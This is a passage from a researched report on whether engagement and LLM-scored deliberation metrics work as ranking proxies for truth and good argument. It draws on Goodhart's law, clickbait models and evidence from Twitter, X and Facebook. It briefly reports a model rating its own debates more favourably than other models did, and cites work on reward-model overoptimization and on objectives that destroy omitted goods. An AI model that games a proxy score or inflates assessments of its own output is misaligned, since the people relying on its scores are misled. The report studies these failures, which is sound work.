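Even then, some agreement comes from chance. The two coders agreed on the level of justification 73.2% of the time, but random coding with the same mix of codes would have matched about 30.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved, here (0.732 − 0.304) / (1 − 0.304) = 0.615. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that can handle more than two coders. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) gives a common interpretation of alpha, in which 0.80 or more is reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 is tentative and anything lower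 is unreliable.

Trained people can take weeks to code a debate, so researchers have turned to language models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that recent models do well on simpler tasks. Thirteen models and three PhD students sorted texts from 14 political science studies into yes-or-no categories. The recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models disagreed mainly on texts that also divided the students, so a mismatch with a human coder is not always the model's mistake. Clearer instructions raised agreement for both models and students.

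The DQI requires finer judgements. Bosley (2025, *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*) gave models a few examples to learn from and reached agreement comparable to human standards, according to Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026, *From DQI to C-DQI*). Shizgal's team had less success when six models applied the index to 100 committee transcripts from the Israeli parliament. Li and colleagues used Google's Gemma 4 to score policy chats in 391 three-person groups, and compared a sample of its scores with those of human raters. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*) tested people and models on debates between AI agents.

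| Study | Who scored the text | Statistic | Justification | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steenbergen and colleagues | Two developers of the index | Kappa | 0.62 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma against the consensus of three people | Correlation | 0.74 | 0.05 to 0.61 |
| Shizgal and colleagues | Six models | Alpha | 0.08 | 0.60 (groups only) |
| Jang and colleagues | Two people | Weighted kappa | 0.19 | 0.64 |
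| Jang and colleagues | Two models, same text | Weighted kappa | 0.27 | 0.72 |

These statistics aren't interchangeable, so small differences between rows mean little. But agreement on justification ranges from good to almost none, and the kind of text probably explains much of this. Some messages in Li's chats gave no reason and others gave several, a difference that is easy to see. Jang's AI agents nearly always gave reasons, so the raters had to decide whether the reasons were complete, and the two people did no better than the two models. Shizgal's models had to give a single score to passages of up to 1,500 words, often with many speakers.

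The 0.05 in Li's study is for respect towards groups. Gemma and the human raters agreed on the code for 73% of messages on this item, but a correlation can be low despite such agreement when most messages get the same code, because the scores vary little. In Shizgal's study, the models agreed best on decorum and civility across several alternative scoring schemes, with alphas up to 0.83. A platform that chose its measures by reliability alone would therefore tend to reward civility more than good reasoning.

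A model also shouldn't score its own writing. In Jang's study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave its own debates 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while two models from other companies gave them 1.95.

Automated scores are more useful for comparing groups than for judging single comments. In Li's study, Gemma and the human raters gave the same total to only 15% of the messages that both considered relevant, although their totals correlated at 0.70. Totals from a second model, Gemini, correlated with Gemma's at 0.77 for single messages and 0.88 for group averages, where random errors partly cancel out. Such scores could help a researcher compare discussions under two rankings, but they are an unreliable basis for deciding which of two comments to show first. Averaging also doesn't remove any consistent bias, such as higher scores for the polished style of educated writers.

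### Properties of a whole discussion

Accuracy and the reasons given can be judged one post at a time, but the range of views, who gets heard and whether people correct errors depend on the posts together. Suppose a feed shows ten well-argued comments in favour of closing a school, each of which deserves a high score. Replacing five of them with equally good comments against closure would leave the average score unchanged, but readers would now see both sides.

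Jang and colleagues showed that scoring each post separately can miss whether participants engage with one another. In one version of their experiment, six AI agents debated for three rounds and could read everything the others said. In another, each agent saw only its own earlier statements. The isolated agents scored slightly higher than the debaters on justification (2.15 against 1.95) and about the same on respect (1.28 against 1.25). In five of the six models tested, the agents' final opinions were also split in nearly the same way in both versions, so a change of mind doesn't prove that anyone listened. People may behave differently from AI agents, but scoring their posts separately has the same limitation. Coding whether each post responds to an earlier one would help, but it wouldn't show whether every side got an answer.

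Scores that combine many features of a comment have the same weakness. AQuA, for example, combines twenty. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) found that groups of language models averaged 2.94 on AQuA, compared with 2.98 for citizens at Europolis, a deliberative event with people from across the European Union.

Researchers have some measures for whole discussions. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the deliberative reasoning index, which compares how far participants agree on the relevant considerations with how far they agree on what to do. If two people share the same concerns but want opposite policies, or want the same policy but share no concerns, the group's reasoning isn't very consistent.

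Shizgal and colleagues measure who gets heard with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone speaks the same number of words and approaches 1 when one person says nearly everything. A committee meeting on disposable shopping bags, with 24 speakers, scored 0.40. On a feed, views matter more than words. If four residents each write 50 words, but one gets 9,700 views and the others get 100 each, the Gini coefficient is 0 for words and 0.72 for views.

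Correction can be measured as the share of people who, having seen an error, later saw the answer to it. That share was 20% in the earlier example of the heating claim. Calculating it requires records of who saw which post and when. Platforms have these records, but outside researchers usually don't.

### Polarization, civility and trust as substitutes

Because truth and deliberative quality are hard to measure, many studies measure polarization, civility or trust instead. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 496 articles on digital media and democracy. The review linked digital media to more political participation and information consumption in some places, but also to lower political trust, more populism and more polarization, especially in established democracies.

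These outcomes are convenient because researchers can use the same measures on any topic without deciding who is right. To measure affective polarization, they ask people to rate how warmly they feel towards each political side, often from 0 to 100, and take the difference. Someone who gives their own side 80 and the other side 25 has a gap of 55. If their rating of their own side drops to 60, the gap falls to 35, even though they like their opponents no better. The gap can also shrink while both sides believe the same falsehood, or grow because people have learned something true and damning about a party.

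Software can easily score the civility of millions of comments, though it makes errors. But a comment's politeness doesn't show whether it is true or helps settle an argument. Some newer scores reward pleasantness more broadly. Wu and Zhao (2025), in *Beyond Likes*, had a language model rate comments from 0 to 10 on principles of positive psychology, such as meaning and good relationships. When people saw these ratings alongside popularity scores, they chose the higher-rated comment 68.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% when they saw popularity alone. Such ratings can therefore influence which comments people prefer, even though a comment could score well by expressing gratitude without giving any reasons for a view.

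Trust surveys often repeat the same questions for decades, so researchers can easily track changes over time. But more trust is an improvement only if the institution deserves it. If a town council had hidden a school's accounts, for example, residents who found out would trust the council less because they were better informed.

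## When a proxy can replace the goal it stands for

Nobody can fact-check every post before a feed loads, so even a platform that wanted to rank for truth or good argument would have to use something cheaper as a stand-in. That can work, as YouTube's mix of clicks and watch time did for retention. A proxy for truth or deliberative quality would have to pass four tests:

1. Correlation: posts with higher scores tend to be better.
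2. Selection: this still holds among the few posts at the top of the ranking, which are the ones people see.
3. Adaptation: it goes on holding after authors learn what the ranker rewards.
4. Coverage: the objective takes in properties of the whole discussion, such as whether people who saw an error also saw the answer.

### Correlation

Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and quality across all the posts the ranker could show, where quality is whichever good the platform wants, such as accuracy. Suppose the two are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and average quality changes linearly with the proxy score. A post that scores *z* standard deviations above average on the proxy then has an expected quality *r* × *z* standard deviations above average.

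The top 1% of posts are those more than 2.326 standard deviations above average on the proxy. Their mean score is the height of the bell curve at that cut-off divided by the share of posts beyond it, or 0.02665 / 0.01 = 2.67. So:

average quality of the top 1% = 2.67 × *r*

One per cent is a realistic figure, since X gathers a few thousand candidates and shows 35.

| Correlation *r* | Average quality of the top 1%, in standard deviations | A post of that quality beats |
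|---|---|---|
| 1 (a perfect measure) | +2.67 | 99.6% of all posts |
| 0.5 | +1.33 | 91% |
| 0.2 | +0.53 | 70% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.2 | −0.53 | 30% |

A weak positive correlation is therefore useful, and an equally weak negative one does as much harm as the positive one does good. The two are hard to tell apart by scrolling, because about three in ten of the top posts are worse than average at *r* = 0.2, and about three in ten are better than average at *r* = −0.2. A few excellent or terrible posts are therefore poor evidence about a ranker.

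Random errors in the quality measure make *r* look closer to zero than it is. If 64% of the variation in a set of accuracy ratings reflects real accuracy, a true correlation of 0.25 will appear as 0.25 × √0.64 = 0.20. Skewed samples are more dangerous, because a correlation calculated only on the claims that fact-checkers picked could be too high or too low.

### Goodhart's law

*r* is fixed in the table, but using a proxy to make decisions can change it. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the version people usually quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The examples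 from feeds are illustrations.

| Form | What goes wrong | In a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the largest lucky errors | A post comes first partly because the model overestimated its replies |
| Extremal | The link holds for ordinary scores but not for extreme ones | Ten replies suggest a point worth answering, and 3,000 suggest a pile-on |
| Causal | The platform raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal | A bigger reply button brings more replies but no better arguments |
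| Adversarial | People with aims of their own act on the proxy | Authors end every post with "Agree or disagree?" |

The regressional form affects every imperfect measure, but it is fairly mild. At *r* = 0.2, the top 1% average 2.67 on the proxy and only 0.53 on quality, which is still better than picking at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests correcting for the error with Bayesian statistics, which here means expecting less of the tallest player than height alone would suggest. In a feed, shrinking every score by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged, so the correction changes the order only if some scores are noisier than others, as with new posts that few people have seen.

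The causal form is easy to miss because the correlation that misleads the platform is real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which concerns language models trained against an imperfect score, gives a hypothetical example in which longer answers are better on average because informative answers happen to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers of the same quality. A platform that gave extra points to long comments could have the same problem.

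### Selection: what happens at the top

The formula 2.67 × *r* assumes that engagement and quality follow a bell curve. Suppose a platform has 10,000 candidate posts. For 9,900 of them, engagement and quality correlate at 0.5. The other 100 are outrage bait, with engagement 5 standard deviations above the average ordinary post and quality 1 standard deviation below it. The correlation across all 10,000 posts is still 0.40, so the formula gives an expected average quality of +1.07 for the top 1% by engagement. But that top 1% consists of the 100 bait posts, whose average quality is −1.

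How common such reversals are depends on the proxy's largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the proxy as the goal plus an independent error and ask what happens as selection gets stricter. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between proxy and goal among top-scoring items fades towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, where large errors are more common, and the goal has an upper limit, stricter selection eventually stops improving quality but does no harm. Under a power law, enormous errors are rare but never negligible. If the errors' tail is thicker than the goal's, the correlation among the top items turns negative, and stricter selection gives worse results.

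For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit: the fraction selected should be no smaller than √(1/*r*² − 1), where *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. At a correlation of 0.9, which would be very good for a platform, that allows selecting about the top half. At 0.99, it allows selecting the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and no available measure of truth or deliberation comes close. If the errors instead follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 is enough to do some good.

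El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between a recommender and its users gives engagement scores thick-tailed errors, which is plausible given how unevenly sharing spreads posts. In their simulation, recommendations gradually change what the user prefers, and that alone makes further optimisation harmful. A test on stored data would not have revealed the problem, because users' recorded behaviour doesn't respond to new recommendations.

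A platform can check the top of its ranking directly by comparing the average quality of the posts users saw with that of a random sample from the same candidates. This is better than measuring the correlation between ranking score and quality among the top posts, which shrinks even when nothing is wrong because the scores there are so similar. If score and quality are jointly normal, for example, an overall correlation of 0.5 drops to 0.18 within the top 1%.

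### Adaptation: authors learn what pays

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for a place in the feed. Each makes one post and chooses how much quality and clickbait to put into it. Both raise engagement, but raising it with clickbait takes less effort. Users like quality, dislike clickbait and ignore any post that would leave them worse off than doing something else. The platform recommends the post with the highest engagement score among those a user would accept.

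Take a simple case in which all users are alike and clickbait costs nothing:

user's benefit = quality − clickbait + 1

engagement = quality + clickbait

The 1 is what a post is worth to the user if its creator makes no effort. A creator who supplies 0.5 units of quality can add 1.5 units of clickbait before users leave. Engagement is then 2, and the user's benefit is 0.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0. A creator who adds less clickbait loses the slot to a rival who adds the full amount. If the platform recommended posts at random, neither quality nor clickbait would improve a post's chances, so creators would make no effort and the user would get 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove more generally that, with identical users and a positive value for effortless posts, engagement ranking leaves users strictly worse off than random recommendation.

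Engagement still tracks quality very well in this model. A better post can carry more clickbait without driving users off, so the best posts also carry the most clickbait and rank highest. If a platform measured only the quality component, engagement would pass as a proxy on both correlation and selection, even though users gained nothing. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey data on tweets and found that angrier tweets had slightly more likes (a rank correlation of 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds). But they used likes as a measure of quality, so this is weak evidence for the pattern.

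How engagement ranking compares with random recommendation depends on the value of posts made without effort. That value seems positive for holiday photos from friends. Reporting on a council's accounts takes work, and a report made without any may be worth nothing. If effortless posts have zero or negative value, engagement ranking and random recommendation tie in the model, and users get nothing from either.

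Whether engagement ranking beats random recommendation also depends on how much users differ. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases where it does and cases where it doesn't, using two types of user, one more tolerant of clickbait than the other. Engagement ranking does better when the types are fairly similar, probably because creators then compete for both at once, and a post with just enough clickbait to leave the less tolerant users with zero utility still benefits the more tolerant ones. When the types are far apart, creators have to pick one audience and have less to gain from investing in quality.

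Making engagement ranking harder to game can lower the average quality of what people consume. If all users are identical, quality falls as clickbait takes more effort to produce, because creators must spend more of their effort on it to keep up. Immorlica and colleagues therefore favour publishing ranking formulas, as X does, so that nobody wastes effort on working them out. But the quality gained this way comes with more clickbait, so users are not necessarily happier.

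Ordinary users adapt, just as professionals do. In Kanik and Hakobyan's *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2024), people enjoy getting likes and seeing their own opinion in the feed. On a polarized topic, people in the middle post one side's view because it gets them more likes. Each of them gains individually, but once they all do it, the middle view disappears from the platform, and on intense topics they end up worse off than if everyone had been sincere. Likes then measure what people think will be popular, which makes them weak evidence of what anyone believes. Kanik and Hakobyan also find that people gain less from pretending if the algorithm shows posts mostly to users who already agree with the posts, a result that critics of filter bubbles might not expect.

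### Crowding out the truth

A ranking can drift from the truth even if no author changes anything, because readers' reactions feed back into it. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model people who want to know a number, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person has a rough estimate, each news item reports another, and both kinds of estimate scatter around the truth. Before clicking, people can see which side an item is on but not how extreme its estimate is, and they tend to click on high-ranked items. After reading an item, they like or share it only if its estimate is close to their own, and people with extreme estimates are more likely to do so.

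The platform gives an item 1 point for each click and η points for each like or share. Suppose a moderate item and an extreme item each get 100 clicks, and 5 readers like the moderate item while 20 like the extreme one. The items tie if η = 0, but if η = 10 the extreme item leads 300 points to 150, so it ranks higher and more people click on it, some of whom also like it.

In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and the items people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6 in the model's units. The distance between what the two sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also rose, so a platform paid for engagement would choose a high η. Germano and colleagues propose weakening that incentive with a small tax on each like or share, which would not require regulators to decide what is true.

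Much of this result follows from the model's assumption that estimates centre on the truth. This makes extreme items wrong by construction, so misinformation and polarization almost inevitably rise together. Germano and colleagues say that their results may change when the truth lies far from the line dividing the two sides. Mill's neglected minority truths could be cases of this kind. If the people most eager to share were right, a high η might help. The model is a good reason to distrust likes and shares on questions where moderate estimates are usually best. Survey evidence on Facebook's 2018 ranking change fits the model's prediction about polarization but does not test its prediction about truth.

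### Coverage: what the objective leaves out

Engagement doesn't measure what users would choose on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare scrolling to eating crisps at a party, where an empty bowl doesn't prove that the guest wanted a refill. They model the user as two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the last one was tempting. The considered self wants to stop at some point but decides only when the impulsive self isn't tempted.

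A session therefore has two phases. While the considered self is still interested, each item is worth *v* on average but costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item there is a probability *q* that this interest continues. Once it ends, each further item costs *W* and gives nothing, and the user gets stuck on another one with probability *p*. Adding up the two phases gives:

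expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

A user who expects a negative benefit doesn't open the app at all. With *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat more tempting | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
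| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

(The last two rows use *p* = 5/6 and *q* = 14/15, rounded here.) Both changes lengthen the session from 10 items to 15, but one eliminates the user's benefit and the other raises it by half. The platform can't tell from session length alone which change it has made. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only how tempting its content is, sessions are longest exactly when the user gains nothing. If the content becomes any more tempting, the user quits altogether, with no earlier sign of displeasure in the session data.

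At least in this model, retention would show when users quit but not the long decline in benefit before that, because users keep coming back as long as they gain anything at all. Tempting content is not always bad. When temptation and value rise together, as they do in a gripping documentary, engagement and benefit can both rise for a while before they diverge. A platform needs other information, such as survey answers, to find out where that happens.

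A user's considered choice still reflects only one person's good. The objective may leave out accurate beliefs across a town, or a debate in which parents get a hearing, even if every user is content. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens to goods that an objective leaves out. Their example is a feed whose true value is the sum of four goods: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They represent limited attention and screen space by requiring that the squares of the four amounts add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being very hard, so the designers have the system maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

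Suppose that the feed starts out strong on diversity and well-being, and that no good can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Partly optimised | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising a feed for a proxy helps at first, because the feed had too little of what the proxy measures. Further optimisation raises the proxy at the expense of everything it leaves out. A team that checked the true value after only the first few months would find that the change had worked.

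Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can end arbitrarily badly for any objective that leaves out at least one good. The proof needs three conditions:

- More of any good is better, and every good uses up some of a shared, limited resource.
- Pushing far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, so that no gain in one good can make up for unlimited losses in another.
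- At least one omitted good can fall very low.

A feed meets these conditions only in part. Diversity can't fall any further once a feed repeats a single view, so the damage is limited. No platform optimises to the limit. The shared resource is the condition most open to dispute, because a good need not suffer if providing it doesn't reduce the objective. If accurate posts were just as engaging as false ones, a ranker could leave accuracy out of its objective without reducing it. Whether a good conflicts with the objective has to be tested with data, separately for each omitted good.

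Two remedies follow from the theory. The platform can hold the omitted goods at their current level and optimise only within that limit. This works in principle, but it requires measuring goods that the platform left out because they were hard to measure. Or the platform can revise the objective at regular intervals to include whatever people care about most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this yields steady gains if the system never reduces one good without increasing another and changes things slowly compared with how often people review it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among several that discuss a blunter approach, which is to limit how hard the system optimises, or in terms of the table, to stop at the middle row.

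An objective that scores posts one at a time cannot reward some goods, such as a mix of views for and against closing the school. To reward such a mix, a ranker needs a term that depends on which posts appear together. X's step against near-identical posts is a term of this kind, but it would let through two differently worded arguments for closure.

### Choosing better signals

So far the results are mostly discouraging, but platforms have many signals to choose from, and some are better than others. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, work out how to weight likes, shares and other behaviours. They judge each behaviour by its faithfulness (how much more often people do it with a post they value than with one they don't), the noise in the platform's predictions of it, and how hard it is for authors to manipulate. In their model, the weights that serve users best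 are:

weight of a behaviour ∝ faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

Suppose that shares have a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.4, while likes have a faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.1. The ratio of faithfulness to variance is 1 for shares and 3 for likes. A like should therefore get three times the weight of a share because the platform can predict likes more accurately, even though a share is a better sign that someone valued the post.

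Resistance to manipulation drops out of the formula for users and matters only to authors. The model has two authors who put equal effort into manipulation, so their efforts cancel, the order stays the same, and both have wasted their time. The clickbait model gives a different result because it rests on a different assumption. Milli and colleagues assume that promotion leaves a post's value unchanged, as when an author buys likes, whereas Immorlica and colleagues assume that promotion itself makes the post worse, as when an author rewrites a calm report as an outraged one. Where manipulation changes the post, a platform should care about resistance for its users' sake as well.

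Milli and colleagues then tried their formula on Facebook data covering about 70 million shared web addresses. They assumed that a "love" reaction means the user valued the link, and set the faithfulness of each other reaction by its correlation with "love". They used one month's data from 2017 to set the weights, then ranked the next month's links that had at least 100,000 views. They compared three sets of weights: their own, one based on faithfulness alone, and Facebook's at the time, which counted every emoji reaction, including anger, as five likes.

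Their weights were highest for "love" and "wow" and produced the most value by their definition. The top links also contained less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's fact-checking partners, and came from sites with better ratings, even though the formula included neither accuracy nor site quality. This result supports the case for proxies, and it didn't come only from demoting anger, since the weights also did better than those based on faithfulness alone.

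The study is good evidence on correlation and selection for widely seen links, but it leaves adaptation and coverage open. It re-ranked the links only on paper, with one list for everybody, so no user saw the new order and no publisher could chase "love" reactions. Heart-warming hoaxes would be an obvious way to do so. Fact-checkers had rated only some of the links. The ranking also scored each link separately, so it ignored whether readers met both sides of an argument.

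### What a passing proxy would look like

To pass on correlation and selection, a proxy must show users better posts than a plausible alternative would, such as a random draw from the same candidates or a chronological feed. A platform could check this inexpensively by drawing 300 posts at random from the candidates and 300 from those it showed, and having politically balanced panels of twelve people rate each post for accuracy. At half a minute per rating, that is 60 hours of work. If the ratings vary about equally in both samples, the check would detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations four times in five. If proxy scores and accuracy ratings follow bell curves and the platform shows the top 1% of candidates, this difference corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.1. The panels' shared mistakes would remain, so fact-checkers should review part of the sample.

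Repeating the same comparison six months later would not be enough to show that the proxy still works after authors adapt to it. If every author had added clickbait, the posts shown might still be better than a random sample of all posts, even though posts as a whole had become worse. The platform would have to compare new posts with those from before the change, or better, with posts by authors whose audiences still had the old ranking. Authors should know the ranking weights during the trial, because they will find them out eventually.

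Coverage needs a different sort of evidence because it can't be measured by sampling single posts. For each property of the discussion it cares about, the platform would need either to add a term to the objective or to set a minimum that the ranking must meet. In the school debate, only a fifth of the people who saw the false heating claim also saw the treasurer's accounts, and the platform might require that at least half do. An engagement score with several such minimums could pass as a proxy even if the score alone fails.

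A proxy that works for one goal may not work for another. A score might favour accurate posts and still bury a parent's post explaining the bus ride, so truth and deliberative quality need separate checks. A proxy also needs checking again when the ranker changes. X changed several of its weights between August and December 2026, so a check of the August ranker would not have shown how the December one behaves.

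## Whether engagement tracks truth and good argument

Engagement is a very weak guide to whether news is accurate. Among political posts, it favours angry and hostile ones, often contrary to what users say they want to see. The evidence on hostility is better than the evidence on truth, because researchers can ask readers whether a post is angry but usually have to judge its accuracy by the site it links to.

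### Links to better and worse news sites

Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, collected every post that linked to a news site on seven platforms in January 2024, more than 10 million posts. They scored the sites by pooling ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They then compared posts by the same user, so that differences in follower numbers between users didn't affect the results. On all seven platforms, people got more likes and reshares when they linked to lower-rated sites. Links to the lowest-rated sites got about 7% more engagement than the same user's links to the highest-rated ones.

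A link one standard deviation higher in quality got only about 0.01 standard deviations less engagement. If we treat this as a correlation of −0.01, the formula 2.67 × *r* puts the top 1% of posts by engagement just 0.03 standard deviations below average quality. By this measure, engagement carries almost no information about quality. High-quality sites still get far more engagement in total, because people link to them much more often.

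Mosleh and colleagues found the same pattern on Mastodon, which doesn't rank by engagement, so they suggest that users' preferences may explain it better than algorithms do. That is a partial defence of the algorithms but not of engagement as an objective, because a ranker that gives people more of what they react to will reproduce any faults in their reactions.

People who work on rankers report a stronger negative link between engagement and quality. Many participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up had seen engagement fall as their platforms' own quality scores rose, especially for posts about politics and health. The way a platform selects posts can create this pattern even if engagement and quality are unrelated across all candidates. If it shows posts that do well on either measure, posts that do badly on both never appear, so the more engaging posts among those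 shown tend to be lower in quality. The participants knew about this problem and still thought the negative link was real, but much of their evidence is private.

Facebook's staff also found in 2020 that users were less likely than average to call posts in the top 1 or 2% for reach "good for the world", and more likely to call them bad for it. But the most popular posts are a tiny part of what people see. In early 2023, the 20 most-viewed Facebook posts in the United States accounted for 0.04% of views there, according to *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024). The top of their own feed matters more for most users.

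### What Twitter's ranker chose

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the ranker chose for them while a cover hid the page. The team also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

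The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations. The "other side" means the participant's political opponents.

| What participants rated | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
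| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If anger ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet the ranker chose would be angrier than 68% of the chronological ones, or 77% for political tweets. The pattern was similar when OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the tweet authors' emotions and politics, so it probably doesn't come from participants misreading tweets they disliked.

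Twitter's experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. Yet study participants wanted its tweets only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, and wanted its political tweets less than the chronological feed's. Participants' choice of accounts to follow can't explain this, because the chronological tweets came from those accounts too.

These results are evidence that engagement is a poor guide to respect, which is one part of deliberative quality. They don't show whether the tweets were accurate or gave reasons. An angry tweet can be right, and participants may have rated some tweets lower for challenging their views, as Mill would have expected.

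The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and it covered only one moment. Studying a single moment could make the effect look too small, because Twitter had been ranking by engagement since 2016. Authors had years to learn which tweets it promoted, so even the chronological tweets may have been angrier than they would have been without that ranking.

### The trouble with replies

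Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, offer an explanation for why a ranker might show people things they don't want. They collected the ranked feed and the followed-accounts feed of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Each user completed a standard psychological survey of 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and the team scored posts for the same values. X's ranker was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them.

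In an article republished by Stuff, the researchers describe looking for the cause in which accounts users followed and which posts they engaged with. Users mostly didn't follow accounts that clashed with their values. They engaged with plenty of posts they agreed with, mainly by liking them, but they often replied to posts that clashed with their values.

Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but a ranker can give them far more influence than that. Suppose a user's 1,000 interactions are 932 likes and 68 replies. With Twitter's 2023 weights, the likes are worth 932 × 0.5 = 466 points and the replies 68 × 13.5 = 918, about two-thirds of the total. With the August 2026 weight of 5, the replies are worth 340 points, or 42%. (X applies its weights to predicted chances, but accurate predictions would add up to about the same.)

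Epstein's team only observed X and didn't change the weight on replies to see whether the clash went away. A later change by X comes closest to such a test. Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait. He said that in July 2026 X had boosted the predictor fifteenfold for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. That fits Epstein's explanation, because the accounts people follow mostly share their values. But Bier didn't explain in the published quotation how X measured ragebait, and X didn't answer 404 Media's request for comment. Epstein's data are from 2024, too early to test Bier's claim.

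The clash was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more strongly to the posts they reply to. Epstein also told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content.

A clash with a user's values isn't obviously bad for debate. Mill wanted people to hear their opponents, and a ranker that learned only from likes might hide those opponents altogether. But the study does show that engagement is a poor record of what people care about. A user may reply because a post made a point worth answering or because it was infuriating, and the ranker scores both replies the same.

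### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking its News Feed for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that interacting with friends and family was better for people than passively watching videos, and that he expected some measures of engagement to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

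The company put the first version of the formula together in little more than a month. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, each interaction earned points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook multiplied an interaction's points by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A comment with at least five different words could count as significant, so "You people are total idiots" would earn as many points as a careful correction or 30 likes.

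The evidence behind the weights was about getting people to interact. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if they received more likes or comments. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out that the document doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

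The change worked by the company's own measures, because it slowed the fall in comments and raised the number of daily users. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, then found the same for 13 other publishers. Data scientists also reported that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

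Publishers and political parties noticed which posts did well on Facebook. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". One BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of Facebook's ranking change. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack opponents harshly but used what worked. Some European parties said they had shifted their policies towards positions that did better on Facebook.

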